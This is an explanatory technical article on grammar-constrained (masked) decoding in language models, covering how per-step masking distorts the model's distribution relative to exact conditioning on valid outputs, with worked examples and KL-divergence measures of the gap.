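# How masking a language model's output to a constraint changes its distribution

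## How masked sampling works and what it can be compared with

Masked sampling, also called constrained decoding or grammar-constrained decoding, makes a language model write in a required format. At each step, software identifies the continuations that would break the format, and a mask sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. The constraint is the rule that defines which complete outputs are valid. It may be the grammar of a programming language, a description of the fields in a data record, or a short list of permitted answers. The mask keeps outputs within the format, but whether they also follow the model's own probabilities among valid outputs depends on what they are compared with.

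### Tokens, sampling and the mask

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer one, a digit or a bracket. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A special end token closes the output. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. The unconstrained distribution, P, is the distribution over complete outputs for a given prompt when no mask is applied.

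To generate text from the probabilities, software picks a token at every step. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so over many runs each complete output appears about as often as P implies. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it produces the same text every time, but that text may not be the most probable complete output. For example, if one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the output has probability 0.30. If another opening token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9, that output has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks the first opening token.

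Suppose a program asks a model to rate a product review from 1 to 5 and requires the answer in JSON, a text format for data made of named fields. The constraint requires an object with a single field, `value`, that holds a number. The model has already written `{"value": `, and only four tokens have a nonzero probability of coming next.

| Next token | Unconstrained probability | Permitted? | Probability after the mask |
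|---|---|---|---|
| `4` | 0.40 | yes | 0.80 |
| `"` (opens a string, such as "four") | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| `null` | 0.20 | no | 0 |
| `5` | 0.10 | yes | 0.20 |

The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.50, which is called the permitted mass. The mask divides each permitted token's probability by this total, so within a single step it does not change their probabilities relative to each other. For example, the token `4` is four times as probable as `5` both before and after masking.

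The next step has its own mask and permitted mass. Suppose that after `4` the model gives 0.90 to the closing brace, 0.06 to a decimal point and 0.04 to a slash, as in "4/5". The mask forbids the slash, so the permitted mass is 0.96 and the brace's probability rises to 0.90 / 0.96 = 0.9375. If the end token is then certain to follow, the unconstrained model finishes with `4}` with probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the masked model does so with probability 0.80 × 0.9375 = 0.75.

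In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) write the same operation in the form that decoding engines use, which adds minus infinity to the logit of each forbidden token, leaves the other logits unchanged, and then applies softmax. Greedy decoding can also use a mask, in which case it takes the most probable permitted token.

### From a schema to a set of permitted tokens

Developers usually specify the constraint as a JSON Schema, a document that names the fields of an object and the type of each, rather than listing permitted tokens by hand. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company's software turns a schema into a mask. The software first converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that generates exactly the valid texts. After every token, it uses the grammar and the text so far to determine which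 tokens may come next, and masks the rest. The permitted tokens therefore change as the text grows. With the `value` schema above, an opening brace is permitted at the very start, but not once the model has written `{"val`.

Alpay and Senturk define a token as permitted if at least one continuation after it leads to a valid output. The end token is permitted only when the text is already valid, so any output that reaches it is valid. A possible completion counts as much as a likely one, even if the model gives it a probability of one in a billion.

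The test depends only on the set of valid texts, so the way a grammar is written doesn't affect the probabilities. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of texts permit the same tokens at every step. However, the way a grammar is written can greatly affect speed. They show this with two equivalent grammars that accept any string over a two-letter alphabet. An engine that tracks every possible parse does a constant amount of work per token with the first grammar, but its work per token grows as the square of the text's length with the second.

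Some engines use a finite-state machine instead of a context-free grammar. This machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot in general match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. OpenAI therefore chose grammars to support schemas that refer to themselves, such as a page element that contains other page elements.

The guarantee covers only outputs that finish, and some do not. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, warns of this problem in JSON mode, an older feature that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. If the prompt does not also ask for JSON, the model may produce whitespace until it hits the token limit. This probably happens because JSON allows whitespace between its elements. When the model would otherwise write prose, nearly all its probability is on forbidden tokens, so the little on whitespace can dominate after rescaling. If this happens at step after step,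 the output obeys the constraint throughout but never becomes a valid object.

### Where masks are in use

Prompting alone often gets a model to follow a format, but not reliably. In OpenAI's 2024 test on complex schemas, its then-new GPT-4o model matched the schema 93% of the time through training alone and 100% of the time with the constraint on. An older GPT-4 model matched it less than 40% of the time. Programs that pass a model's output directly to other programs need it to match the schema every time, and by 2026 schema enforcement is a standard feature of the large commercial interfaces.

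OpenAI offers it for the model's replies and for function calls, which are messages a model produces to trigger an action in a program, such as a database query. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents the equivalent for Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.1 and calls the method constrained sampling with compiled grammars. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* applies the method to the arguments of tool calls, so that a booking function that expects a number receives 2 rather than "two". Google's *Structured outputs* states that replies from its Gemini models will follow a supplied schema. Liu and Koo (2024), in *Mastering Controlled Generation with Gemini 1.5*, attribute this to a Google technique called controlled decoding, but the name doesn't show whether forbidden tokens get probability zero.

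Open-source software documents the method more explicitly. Guidance, a library that Microsoft released in 2023, popularised the approach, and its documentation says that the method sets the probabilities of all invalid tokens to zero. The library's redesigned parsing engine, LLGuidance, now also runs inside the Chromium browser and inside llama.cpp and SGLang, two programs for serving language models. *Structured Outputs*, from the widely used serving engine vLLM, lists four kinds of constraint: a JSON schema, a regular expression (a pattern for strings), a grammar, or a choice from a list.

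Commercial masks differ from the textbook version in ways that affect measurement. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let a safety refusal override the schema, and both warn that output cut off at the token limit may be invalid. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final response, not to the reasoning the model writes beforehand, so the mask acts on a distribution that the reasoning has already shaped.

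The enforced rule can also be looser or narrower than the one a developer has in mind. OpenAI's interface can restrict a number to a range. Anthropic's rejects schemas with numerical limits, so the rating example would have to either accept any number or list the five permitted values. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list, so Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3". Anyone checking a masked model against a standard has to define "valid" as the engine does.

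### Two measures of distance

Researchers mostly use two quantities to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. One is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give each outcome. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one event. For example, if one distribution gives the answers `true` and `false` probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2, each probability differs by 0.2, so the total variation is half of 0.4, or 0.2.

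KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) works with ratios. For each outcome, take the logarithm of its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second, then average these logarithms with the first distribution's probabilities as weights. In the example, with natural logarithms, this gives

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.

KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it has no upper limit. It depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping them here gives about 0.092. It is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under the first, which happens constantly with masks because they work by setting probabilities to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, which Alpay and Senturk use in their bounds, total variation is never more than the square root of half the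 KL divergence. Here that limit is about 0.229, and the total variation is 0.2.

### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison is between the unconstrained distribution P and the masked distribution, which gives the probabilities of complete outputs when a mask acts at every step. The two differ whenever the mask removes anything, and the size of the difference carries little information. In the table above, the total variation between the two columns is exactly 0.50, the same as the probability the mask removed.

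The same holds for complete outputs. Each step divides by a permitted mass of at most one, so a mask never lowers the probability of a valid output, and only invalid outputs lose probability. As long as masked generation always finishes, the total variation from P equals the probability that the unconstrained model would have written something invalid. For a model that breaks the format 30% of the time, the distance is 0.30. This distance measures how often the model breaks the format, not how the mask distributes probability among valid outputs, so the debated questions concern the other two comparisons.

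One comparison is with the conditional distribution, which is P restricted to valid complete outputs and rescaled once. Rejection sampling draws from it exactly by letting the model write freely, checking the finished text, and starting over if the text is invalid. This preserves the relative probabilities of valid outputs, so an answer that was three times as probable as another in P remains so. Total variation distance from P cannot distinguish the conditional distribution from the masked one, because both only raise the probabilities of valid outputs and are therefore equally far from P.

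Many developers did something close to rejection sampling before masks became common. OpenAI lists "retrying requests repeatedly" among developers' earlier workarounds, and a program that resends the same request until the reply parses is drawing from the conditional distribution. The average number of attempts is one divided by the probability of a valid output, which is about 1.08 at a 93% success rate and 50 at 2%. For a long program in a strict grammar, the success rate may be far lower. A mask needs only one attempt, so moving from retries to masks saved time, but it also changed the distribution that outputs are drawn from.

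*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compares the definitions of masked sampling and the conditional distribution. Masked sampling sets the probability of each forbidden next token to zero and rescales the rest at every step. The conditional distribution sets the probability of every whole output that violates the constraint to zero and rescales the rest once. The two distributions can differ, as Alpay and Senturk prove, because the mask does not depend on how probable a valid ending is after each permitted token.

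The last comparison is with the accuracy a user wants. Lee and colleagues define a "format tax" as a model's performance when it answers freely minus its performance under a format requirement. Performance here is measured against the correct answer rather than any distribution of the model's, so accuracy and fidelity to the conditional distribution can move in opposite directions. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example actually gave the product a 5, but the model's conditional distribution puts most of its weight on 4. A distortion that favoured 5 would take the sampler further from that distribution and make it right more often.

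A valid format also doesn't guarantee correct content. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 100% on schemas but warned that the model may still make mistakes inside the fields. Liu and Koo note that the model may invent content for a required field when the prompt lacks the information to fill it.

Format prompts also complicate accuracy comparisons. A developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt as well, which changes P itself, and with it the conditional distribution, before the mask forbids any token. Lee and colleagues separate the two effects by keeping the prompt fixed and switching only the mask on and off, and they attribute most of the accuracy lost by the open-weight models they tested to the prompt. Users of a commercial interface cannot always do the same. When a developer turns on structured outputs, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that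 explains the expected format, so comparing results with the feature on and off measures the combined effect of the prompt and the mask.

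## Masking token by token versus conditioning on a valid whole

The masked and conditional distributions both give every invalid output zero probability, but they divide the model's probability for each valid output by different numbers.

### Two divisors

Let w be a valid output whose tokens are w₁, w₂ and so on, up to the end token wₙ. The unconstrained model gives it the probability

P(w) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

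where the bar means "given". The mask divides each factor by the permitted mass at that step. The product of the permitted masses along the output is its mask weight, W(w), so

masked probability of w = P(w) / W(w).

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive the same formula. The conditional distribution divides instead by P(valid), the total probability that the unconstrained model gives to valid outputs:

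conditional probability of w = P(w) / P(valid).

For a given prompt and constraint, conditioning divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, P(valid), so the ratio between any two valid outputs stays as it was in P. Masking divides by W(w), which can differ from one output to another. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) shows that masking therefore multiplies the ratio of P(a) to P(b), for valid outputs a and b, by W(b)/W(a). An output gains most if it passes through a step where the model gave nearly all its probability to forbidden tokens.

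Alpay and Senturk use a small example to prove that the two distributions can differ. The vocabulary consists of the letters a and b and an end token, and the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model's next-token probabilities are as follows.

| Text so far | Next is a | Next is b | Next is end | Permitted | Permitted mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | a, b | 1 |
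| a | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | end | 0.1 |
| b | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | a | 0.01 |
| ba | 0 | 0 | 1 | end | 1 |

The unconstrained model writes exactly "a" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and exactly "ba" with probability 0.4 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.004. P(valid) is the sum, 0.064. The mask weights are 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for "a" and 1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for "ba".

| Output | P | W | Masked (P / W) | Conditional (P / 0.064) |
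|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9375 |
| ba | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.0625 |

In P, "a" is 15 times as probable as "ba". The conditional distribution keeps that ratio, but masking reduces it to 1.5. The total variation distance between the conditional and masked distributions is 0.3375.

The mask changes nothing at the first step, because either letter can begin a valid output. After that, only one token is permitted at each step, so the first letter determines the whole output. Without the mask, 99% of the texts that begin with b continue with a second b and become invalid, while 90% of those that begin with a become invalid. The masked sampler draws the first letter without using these percentages, and they have no effect at the next step because rescaling gives the only permitted token a probability of 1.

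### The exact next-token rule

A sampler could still produce the conditional distribution one token at a time if it knew the future validity of each beginning, which is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from there, ends in a valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call this quantity expected future grammaticality, and Alpay and Senturk call it survival probability. Write h(x) for the future validity of a beginning x, and xt for x followed by the token t. By Bayes' rule, the probability that t comes next, given that the finished output is valid, is

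P(t | x) × h(xt) / h(x).

The rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance of a valid ending after it, then divides by h(x), which is the same for every candidate token and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, h is 0.1 after a, 0.01 after b and 0.064 at the start, so the letter a gets 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.064 = 0.9375, the correct conditional probability.

Multiplying the probabilities this rule gives for each token of a valid output produces the earlier formula. The h in each step's numerator cancels the h in the next step's denominator. The only h terms left are the h of the finished output, which is 1, divided by the h of the empty text, which is P(valid).

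A mask follows the same rule, except that it replaces every non-zero future validity with 1. Forbidden tokens keep their future validity of zero. In the example, 0.1 and 0.01 both become 1.

Probability theorists call the exact rule a Doob h-transform, after the mathematician Joseph Doob. It reweights each step of a random process so that the process behaves as if a given future event were certain to happen. Alpay and Senturk show that sampling from the conditional distribution is such a transform, where the event is a valid ending.

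### When the two distributions agree

If W is the same for every valid output, the mask divides all their probabilities by the same constant, so the masked distribution equals the conditional one. For a single step, Alpay and Senturk prove that the masked and conditional probabilities of the next token coincide exactly when every permitted token has the same future validity, even if that validity is very low. If the future validity h were 0.01 after both letters in the example, the model without the mask would write something valid only 1% of the time, yet the mask would still give each letter its exact conditional probability.

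When the permitted tokens' future validities are not equal, they prove that the KL divergence of the masked next-token distribution from the conditional one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest future validity to the smallest. This bound is loose. In the "a" and "ba" example, the bound is 2.30, while the actual divergence is 0.47. The limit it implies for total variation is 1.07, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. When the largest future validity is only 1.1 times the smallest, that limit falls to about 0.22.

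The two formulas also give a simpler limit. If masked generation always finishes, the masked and conditional distributions both start from P and add a total of 1 − P(valid) to the probabilities of the valid outputs. They can differ only in how they divide this extra probability, so the total variation distance between them is at most 1 − P(valid). The distance can therefore be large only if the model often breaks the format. For a model that keeps to the format 93% of the time, it is at most 0.07.

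A fixed opening, where every valid output must begin with the same tokens, is an easy case. The permitted masses for those tokens contribute equally to W for every valid output. Pachet and Roy (2026) note in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that exact sampling then amounts to starting from the opening and letting the model continue.

In the product rating example from the previous section, whether the mask is exact depends on how probable the slash is after `5`. The permitted mass was 0.50 when the model chose between `4` and `5`, and 0.96 after `4`, where the mask removed a slash. Assume that the mask removes nothing later on. If the slash is equally probable after `5`, both ratings have a W of 0.48 and the mask is exact. If the model writes "5/5" more often, so that the slash has probability 0.52 after `5`, W for that rating falls to 0.24. The mask still gives `4` and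 `5` probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, but the conditional distribution gives them 0.89 and 0.11.

Masking can distort the distribution even when the model gives every token equal probability. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) consider a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output must contain exactly one 1. The valid outputs 001, 010 and 100 are equally probable in P, so each has a conditional probability of 1/3. Under the mask, the first digit is 1 half the time, and the rest must then be zeros, so 100 gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The mask weights are 0.25 for 100 and 0.5 for each of the others.

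Masking distorts the same model's distribution far more with ten digits. Masked sampling still puts a 1 in first place half the time, where the conditional distribution gives 1/10, and it puts a 1 in last place with probability 1/512. Pachet and Roy observe that a constraint is easy to enforce exactly when the first few tokens settle it, since software can add up the probabilities of all permitted openings. A mask doesn't compute those sums, so it distorts the distribution here even with only three tokens.

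A mask can also counteract part of the prompt. Park and colleagues consider a prompt that asks for a binary string ending in 1, which Mixtral-8x7B produced about 90% of the time. Their grammar accepts only five-digit strings, and the only one it allows to begin with 0 is 00000. The conditional distribution gives 00000 a low probability, because the model seldom writes a string that ends in 0 when given this prompt. Under the mask, any output that begins with 0 has to become 00000, so the sampler produces 00000 as often as the model starts with 0.

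Li and colleagues report a case in which a real code model is completing a program that uses PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library, and needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's top choice, with 57.44% probability, is `matrix_rank`, which this version of the library no longer has. Its second choice is the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, at 19.21%. The function `matrix_power`, which does something else, has 0.20%. A mask that permits only existing functions raises `matrix_power` to 57.70% but `linalg.matrix_rank` only to 20.12%.

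This happens because the nonexistent `matrix_rank` starts with the same token as some existing functions, so the mask permits `matrix`, which the model picks 60.46% of the time. After `matrix_`, the model gives 99.59% to `rank`. The mask removes `rank` and rescales the remaining 0.41% to 100%. As a result, the right function is about 96 times as probable as `matrix_power` in P but only about a third as probable under the mask. Li and colleagues calculate that removing `matrix_rank` and rescaling whole outputs would cut the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%.

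### Outputs that never finish, and greedy decoding

The formulas describe complete outputs, but masked generation does not always produce one. When it doesn't, the masked distribution can diverge far from the conditional one, as with the run of whitespace that JSON mode can generate. Suppose that at the start, and after every whitespace token, a model assigns probability 0.99 to prose, 0.0099 to more whitespace and 0.0001 to an opening brace, and that it always completes a valid object after a brace. The mask removes the prose and rescales the rest, so whitespace gets 0.99 and the brace 0.01. After 100 tokens, the output still has a 37% chance of being all whitespace.

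The exact rule gives nearly the opposite result. The future validity is 1 after the brace but only about 0.0001 after whitespace, because the model would probably write prose next. The brace therefore gets 99% of the probability at the first step.

Such delays become failures when output length is limited. Dang and colleagues note that a masked model can keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes the same problem in programs that translate sentences into formal graphs, where completing a valid beginning can take more tokens than remain. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) therefore limits its guarantee to what the decoder can emit and does not guarantee that decoding will terminate.

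Dang and colleagues measured how often masked generation fails to finish on 1,000 function-calling tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a budget of 128 tokens and groups of 4 or 16 weighted samples. With an ordinary mask, about 95% of outputs satisfied the constraint in JSON, and 98% to 99% did in a Python-like syntax. A mask that also forbids any token from which no valid ending fits in the remaining budget raised all of these figures to 100%. It took 1.10 times as long as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for the ordinary mask. The stricter mask prevents failures to finish, but it still distorts the distribution because it ignores how likely each valid ending is.

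Greedy decoding produces a single output, so there is no distribution to distort, and the natural standard is the most probable valid output. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* proves that greedy decoding picks the same tokens with and without a mask until the mask first rejects a token. The mask therefore changes nothing if the unmasked output is valid. After a rejection, greedy decoding keeps the tokens it has already picked and continues from there. In the PyTorch case, it picks `matrix`, then the underscore, then `power` because the mask forbids `rank`, although `linalg.matrix_rank` is by far the more probable output.

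### Label bias

Researchers found this kind of error in sequence labelling long before they applied constraints to language models. In *Conditional Random Fields*, Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira (2001) studied models that label each item in a sequence, such as each word with its part of speech. In one common design, the maximum entropy Markov model, the model moves from state to state as it processes the sequence, and the probabilities of the possible next states sum to one. All the probability that arrives at a state must therefore pass to its successors, however badly they fit the next input. Léon Bottou had named this "conservation of score mass" in 1991. Lafferty and colleagues called the resulting bias towards states with few successors the label bias problem.

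In one example, a model must tell the words "rib" and "rob" apart, letter by letter. It has one path for each word, and both fit the letter r, so the probability splits about equally between them. When the letter i arrives, it contradicts the path for "rob", but the state on that path has only one way out, so it passes on all the probability it received. The two words end up about equally probable whatever the middle letter was. If one of them was slightly more common in the training data, the model chooses that one every time.

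In masked sampling, a low total probability on the permitted tokens is evidence against the branch, and rescaling that total to one erases the evidence. *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (2021) describes the problem in a similar setting, a model that writes code by choosing among the actions a grammar allows. Where fewer actions are available, each one tends to get a higher probability, so the model favours early choices that lead to small sets later. With a mask, though, the number of permitted tokens matters less than the probability they had before masking. If the only permitted token is a closing bracket that the model was going to write anyway, the mask changes nothing.

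The analogy is limited because label bias, in the original sense, arises when a model must choose a label before it has read the rest of the input. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) notes that if a model reads the whole input first, rescaling at every step is in principle as expressive as rescaling once, though the paper argues that inexact decoding introduces a related bias. Similarly, the exact next-token rule rescales at every step and has no bias, so the bias in masking comes from leaving out future validity, not from generating one token at a time.

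Lafferty and colleagues avoided the problem with the conditional random field, which scores the whole sequence of labels and rescales once. This was practical because each label in their chains interacts directly only with its neighbours, so a product of small matrices can sum the scores of every possible sequence. This shortcut is not available for a language model, because its next token may depend on everything before it.

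### Why exact conditioning is usually intractable

Computing a future validity directly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love". For a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of T tokens, the sum covers roughly V^T sequences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of 20 tokens, that is roughly 10^100 sequences.

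Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) note in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* that conditioning is often intractable even for a constraint as simple as a keyword at the end of a sentence, citing a 1996 result by Roth. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) adds that the probabilities needed for conditioning are often provably hard even to approximate. Park and colleagues explain that a program can handle a grammar rule by rule but can't break down the model this way, because a neural network computes the probability of the last token from all the earlier ones.

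Pachet and Roy give a short proof that the probability of satisfying a constraint can be hard to compute, even for the constraint "exactly L tokens, then stop". For any logical formula with m true-or-false variables, they build a model that first writes a random bit for each variable. If the bits make the formula true, the model ends there; if not, it writes one more token before it ends. Each next-token probability is quick to compute, because checking one set of values is quick. But the probability that the output stops right after the m bits equals the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2^m. Computing it therefore requires counting the solutions, a #P-hard problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. A variant of the proof shows that finding the most probable valid output, the target of greedy decoding, is also hard in general.

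Training a new model cannot always reproduce the conditional distribution. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove that for some models and constraints, both quick to evaluate, no model with quickly computable next-token probabilities has this distribution. Their proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. A model with the conditional distribution would give positive probability only to puzzles that have a solution, so its next-token probabilities would reveal which puzzles those are. The theorem assumes that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, which most computer scientists believe. Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves invalid outputs possible, because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

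This difficulty doesn't arise for models with a small memory. In a Markov model, the next symbol depends on a limited state, so a program can compute future validity by working backwards from the end. Zhang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, which has a limited number of internal states, to imitate the language model, then use it to approximate future validity. Later samplers build on this idea.

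These worst-case results rely on contrived models and do not imply that a particular language model is hard to condition on a particular JSON schema. In practice, the difficulty arises when the model rarely produces valid output. If half of all unconstrained outputs are valid, rejection sampling is exact and needs two attempts on average. Software can also estimate a future validity by sampling many continuations and counting the valid ones. A sample of 1,000 is enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.4. But if the true values are one in a million and one in ten million, the software will almost certainly see no valid continuations in either case, so it cannot estimate the tenfold ratio that the exact rule requires.

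### Is the conditional distribution the right standard?

Calling the mask's effect a distortion assumes that a sampler should aim for the conditional distribution. Kim and colleagues give the main mathematical reason to do so. Among all distributions that produce only valid outputs, the conditional one has the smallest KL divergence from P, so it changes the model's distribution no more than the constraint requires. It is called the information projection of P. In the "a" and "ba" example, its divergence from P is 2.75, and the masked distribution's is 3.22.

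This argument depends on the choice of measure, however, because the masked distribution is as close to P in total variation as the conditional distribution is. Another reason to prefer the conditional distribution is that it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of every pair of valid outputs, which Li and colleagues define as their goal. Those ratios carry what the model has drawn from the prompt that the constraint doesn't include, such as the request for a final 1 or the need for the rank of a matrix. The masked distribution also depends on where in an output the forbidden tokens occur, and it is hard to think of a reason why a user would want that to matter.

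How good a standard the conditional distribution is also depends on how well P ranks valid outputs, and P may rank them poorly when they are rare. Suppose a program requires a JSON object but the prompt asks an ordinary question. The model almost always writes prose. It writes an empty object `{}` nine times in ten million, and an object with the correct answer once in ten million. The conditional distribution therefore returns the empty object 90% of the time. Rejection sampling would do the same, and would need a million attempts on average for each valid output. Training does little to make the relative probability of two such improbable texts accurate, and short outputs have an advantage because each additional token multiplies the probability by at most one.

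The mask's distortion helps accuracy when a valid correct answer's mask weight is below P(valid), because the mask then gives that answer more probability than the conditional distribution does. If "ba" were the correct answer in the example, masked sampling would be right 40% of the time, compared with 6.25% for the conditional distribution. If "a" were correct, masked sampling would be right 60% of the time, compared with 93.75%. The conditional distribution favours accuracy only to the extent that the model already ranks the better valid output higher.

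In the PyTorch case, valid outputs are not rare, and the model's ranking of them is informative. The removed function takes 57.44% of P, so at most 42.56% is valid, and the correct function has a conditional probability of at least 45%. The objection about rare outputs is strongest when the prompt gives no hint of the required format. A prompt that specifies the format can weaken the objection by changing P so that valid outputs become common and their relative probabilities reflect the content of the answer. The higher P(valid) also strengthens the guarantee that the mask stays close to the conditional distribution.

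## Measuring the gap, and the first experiments on grammars

The masked and conditional distributions are equally far from P in total variation, so total variation can't measure the distortion that masking adds. KL divergence can, because it splits the masked distribution's distance from P into the minimum for any sampler that produces only valid outputs and the extra distance caused by masking token by token.

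### Splitting the distance from P

Write KL(A‖B) for the KL divergence of A from B, which averages log(A/B) using A's probabilities. The conditional probability of a valid output w is P(w) / P(valid), so

log(masked(w) / P(w)) = log(masked(w) / conditional(w)) + log(1 / P(valid)).

The last term is the same for every valid output. If masked generation always finishes, it produces only valid outputs, and averaging over them gives

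KL(masked‖P) = KL(masked‖conditional) + log(1 / P(valid)).

The derivation assumes only that the mask's outputs are valid, so the same equation holds for any other sampler of valid outputs. The term log(1 / P(valid)) depends only on the model, the prompt and the constraint, so it is the same for every such sampler. The other term is zero for rejection sampling, so it measures what masking adds.

In the "a" and "ba" example from the previous section, the masked sampler's distance from P is 3.22 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which splits into 0.47 + 2.75. An exact sampler would still be 2.75 nats from P, about 85% of the masked sampler's distance.

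*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) measures distortion as KL(masked‖P). The masked probability of an output w is P(w) / W(w), so this divergence is the average of log(1/W), which is the sum of log(1 / permitted mass) over all steps. The paper calls this sum the "projection tax". It correctly measures the distance from P, but it overstates what masking adds.

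The difference matters most for formats with a fixed opening. Suppose every valid output must start with a brace, and the model gives the brace a probability of 0.001 because it usually starts with prose. That step alone adds 6.9 nats to the projection tax. But masking a fixed opening doesn't change the relative probabilities of valid outputs, and rejection sampling adds the same 6.9 nats. In a toy example from Reddy and colleagues, a model must answer an algebra question inside a small JSON object. The permitted mass is below 0.53 at every step and near zero at the first few. The model would therefore seldom write this format without the mask, but these figures don't measure how far the mask has changed the odds between one answer and another. Reddy and colleagues note that the reweighting among valid outputs comes from variation in the permitted masses.

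They also prove that at any single step the mask makes the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that removes the forbidden tokens. But making the smallest change at each step does not produce the smallest change overall, which only the conditional distribution achieves.

### Estimating the avoidable part from mask weights

The avoidable part can also be written in terms of W alone. Multiplying an output's masked probability, P(w) / W(w), by W(w) gives back P(w). Summing over all valid outputs therefore shows that the average of W over masked samples is P(valid). Substituting this into the split gives

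KL(masked‖conditional) = log(average of W) − average of log W.

The right side is zero when W is the same for every output and positive otherwise, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. In the example, the average of W is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064, whose logarithm is −2.75. The average of log W is −3.22, so the gap is 0.47.

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that can be used to check the formula. They simulated a model that writes three letters, each equally likely to be A, B or C, declared some of the 27 sequences invalid, and drew 10,000 samples with an ordinary mask. They then measured the KL divergence of the samples from the conditional distribution, which is easy to compute here because all valid sequences are equally probable. The formula gives nearly the same values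 as their measurements.

| Valid sequences | Gap from the formula | Gap measured by Melcer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All except AAA and AAC | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| AAC, and everything that starts with B or C | 0.381 | 0.384 |
| AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | 0.173 | 0.177 |
| AAA and BAA | 0 | 0.000 |

In the last row, only two of the 27 sequences are valid, so the unavoidable term is large, at 2.6 nats. The mask still adds nothing, because both sequences have the same W.

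A program can use the formula to test a real model with little computation and without drawing any unconstrained outputs. It keeps the unmasked probabilities, records the permitted mass at each step, multiplies these masses to get W for each masked sample, and puts the sample averages into the formula.

This estimate can fail badly when a few rare samples have most of the weight. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 masked outputs take a route with a W of one in a million, and the remaining one takes a route with a W of 0.5. P(valid) is then about 0.0005, and the rare route contributes 99.8% of it. A run of 100 samples misses that route 90% of the time, and when it does, all the recorded weights are equal and the estimated gap is zero. The true gap is 6.2 nats, because the conditional distribution would take the rare route almost every time.

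This estimate tends to make the gap look smaller than it is. It is too low on average at any sample size, because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true average. Long outputs are especially prone to this error, since W is a product of many factors and can vary by orders of magnitude between outputs. If the model writes valid outputs reasonably often, it is safer to estimate P(valid) separately, by drawing unconstrained outputs and counting the valid ones, and to use the masked samples only for the average of log W.

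### Which steps cause the gap

The KL divergence for whole outputs is the sum of the one-step divergences between the masked and conditional next-token probabilities, averaged over masked outputs. In the "a" and "ba" example, the entire 0.47 comes from the first step, where the sampler chooses between the letters. After that, only one token is possible, so the two distributions are identical.

The projection tax appears at a different point in the sequence. It is zero at the first step, where the mask forbids nothing and the permitted mass is 1. All 3.22 nats come from the later steps, where the mask blocks the model's preferred continuation. A low permitted mass therefore shows where the constraint conflicts with the model, but the choice that led to the conflict may have come much earlier.

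Alpay and Senturk derive the one-step gap while proving the bound described in the previous section. It has the same form as the formula for W:

one-step gap = log(average of h) − average of log h,

where h is the future validity after each permitted token and the averages use the masked probabilities. The average of h is at most the largest h, and the average of log h is at least the logarithm of the smallest, so the gap is at most the logarithm of their ratio.

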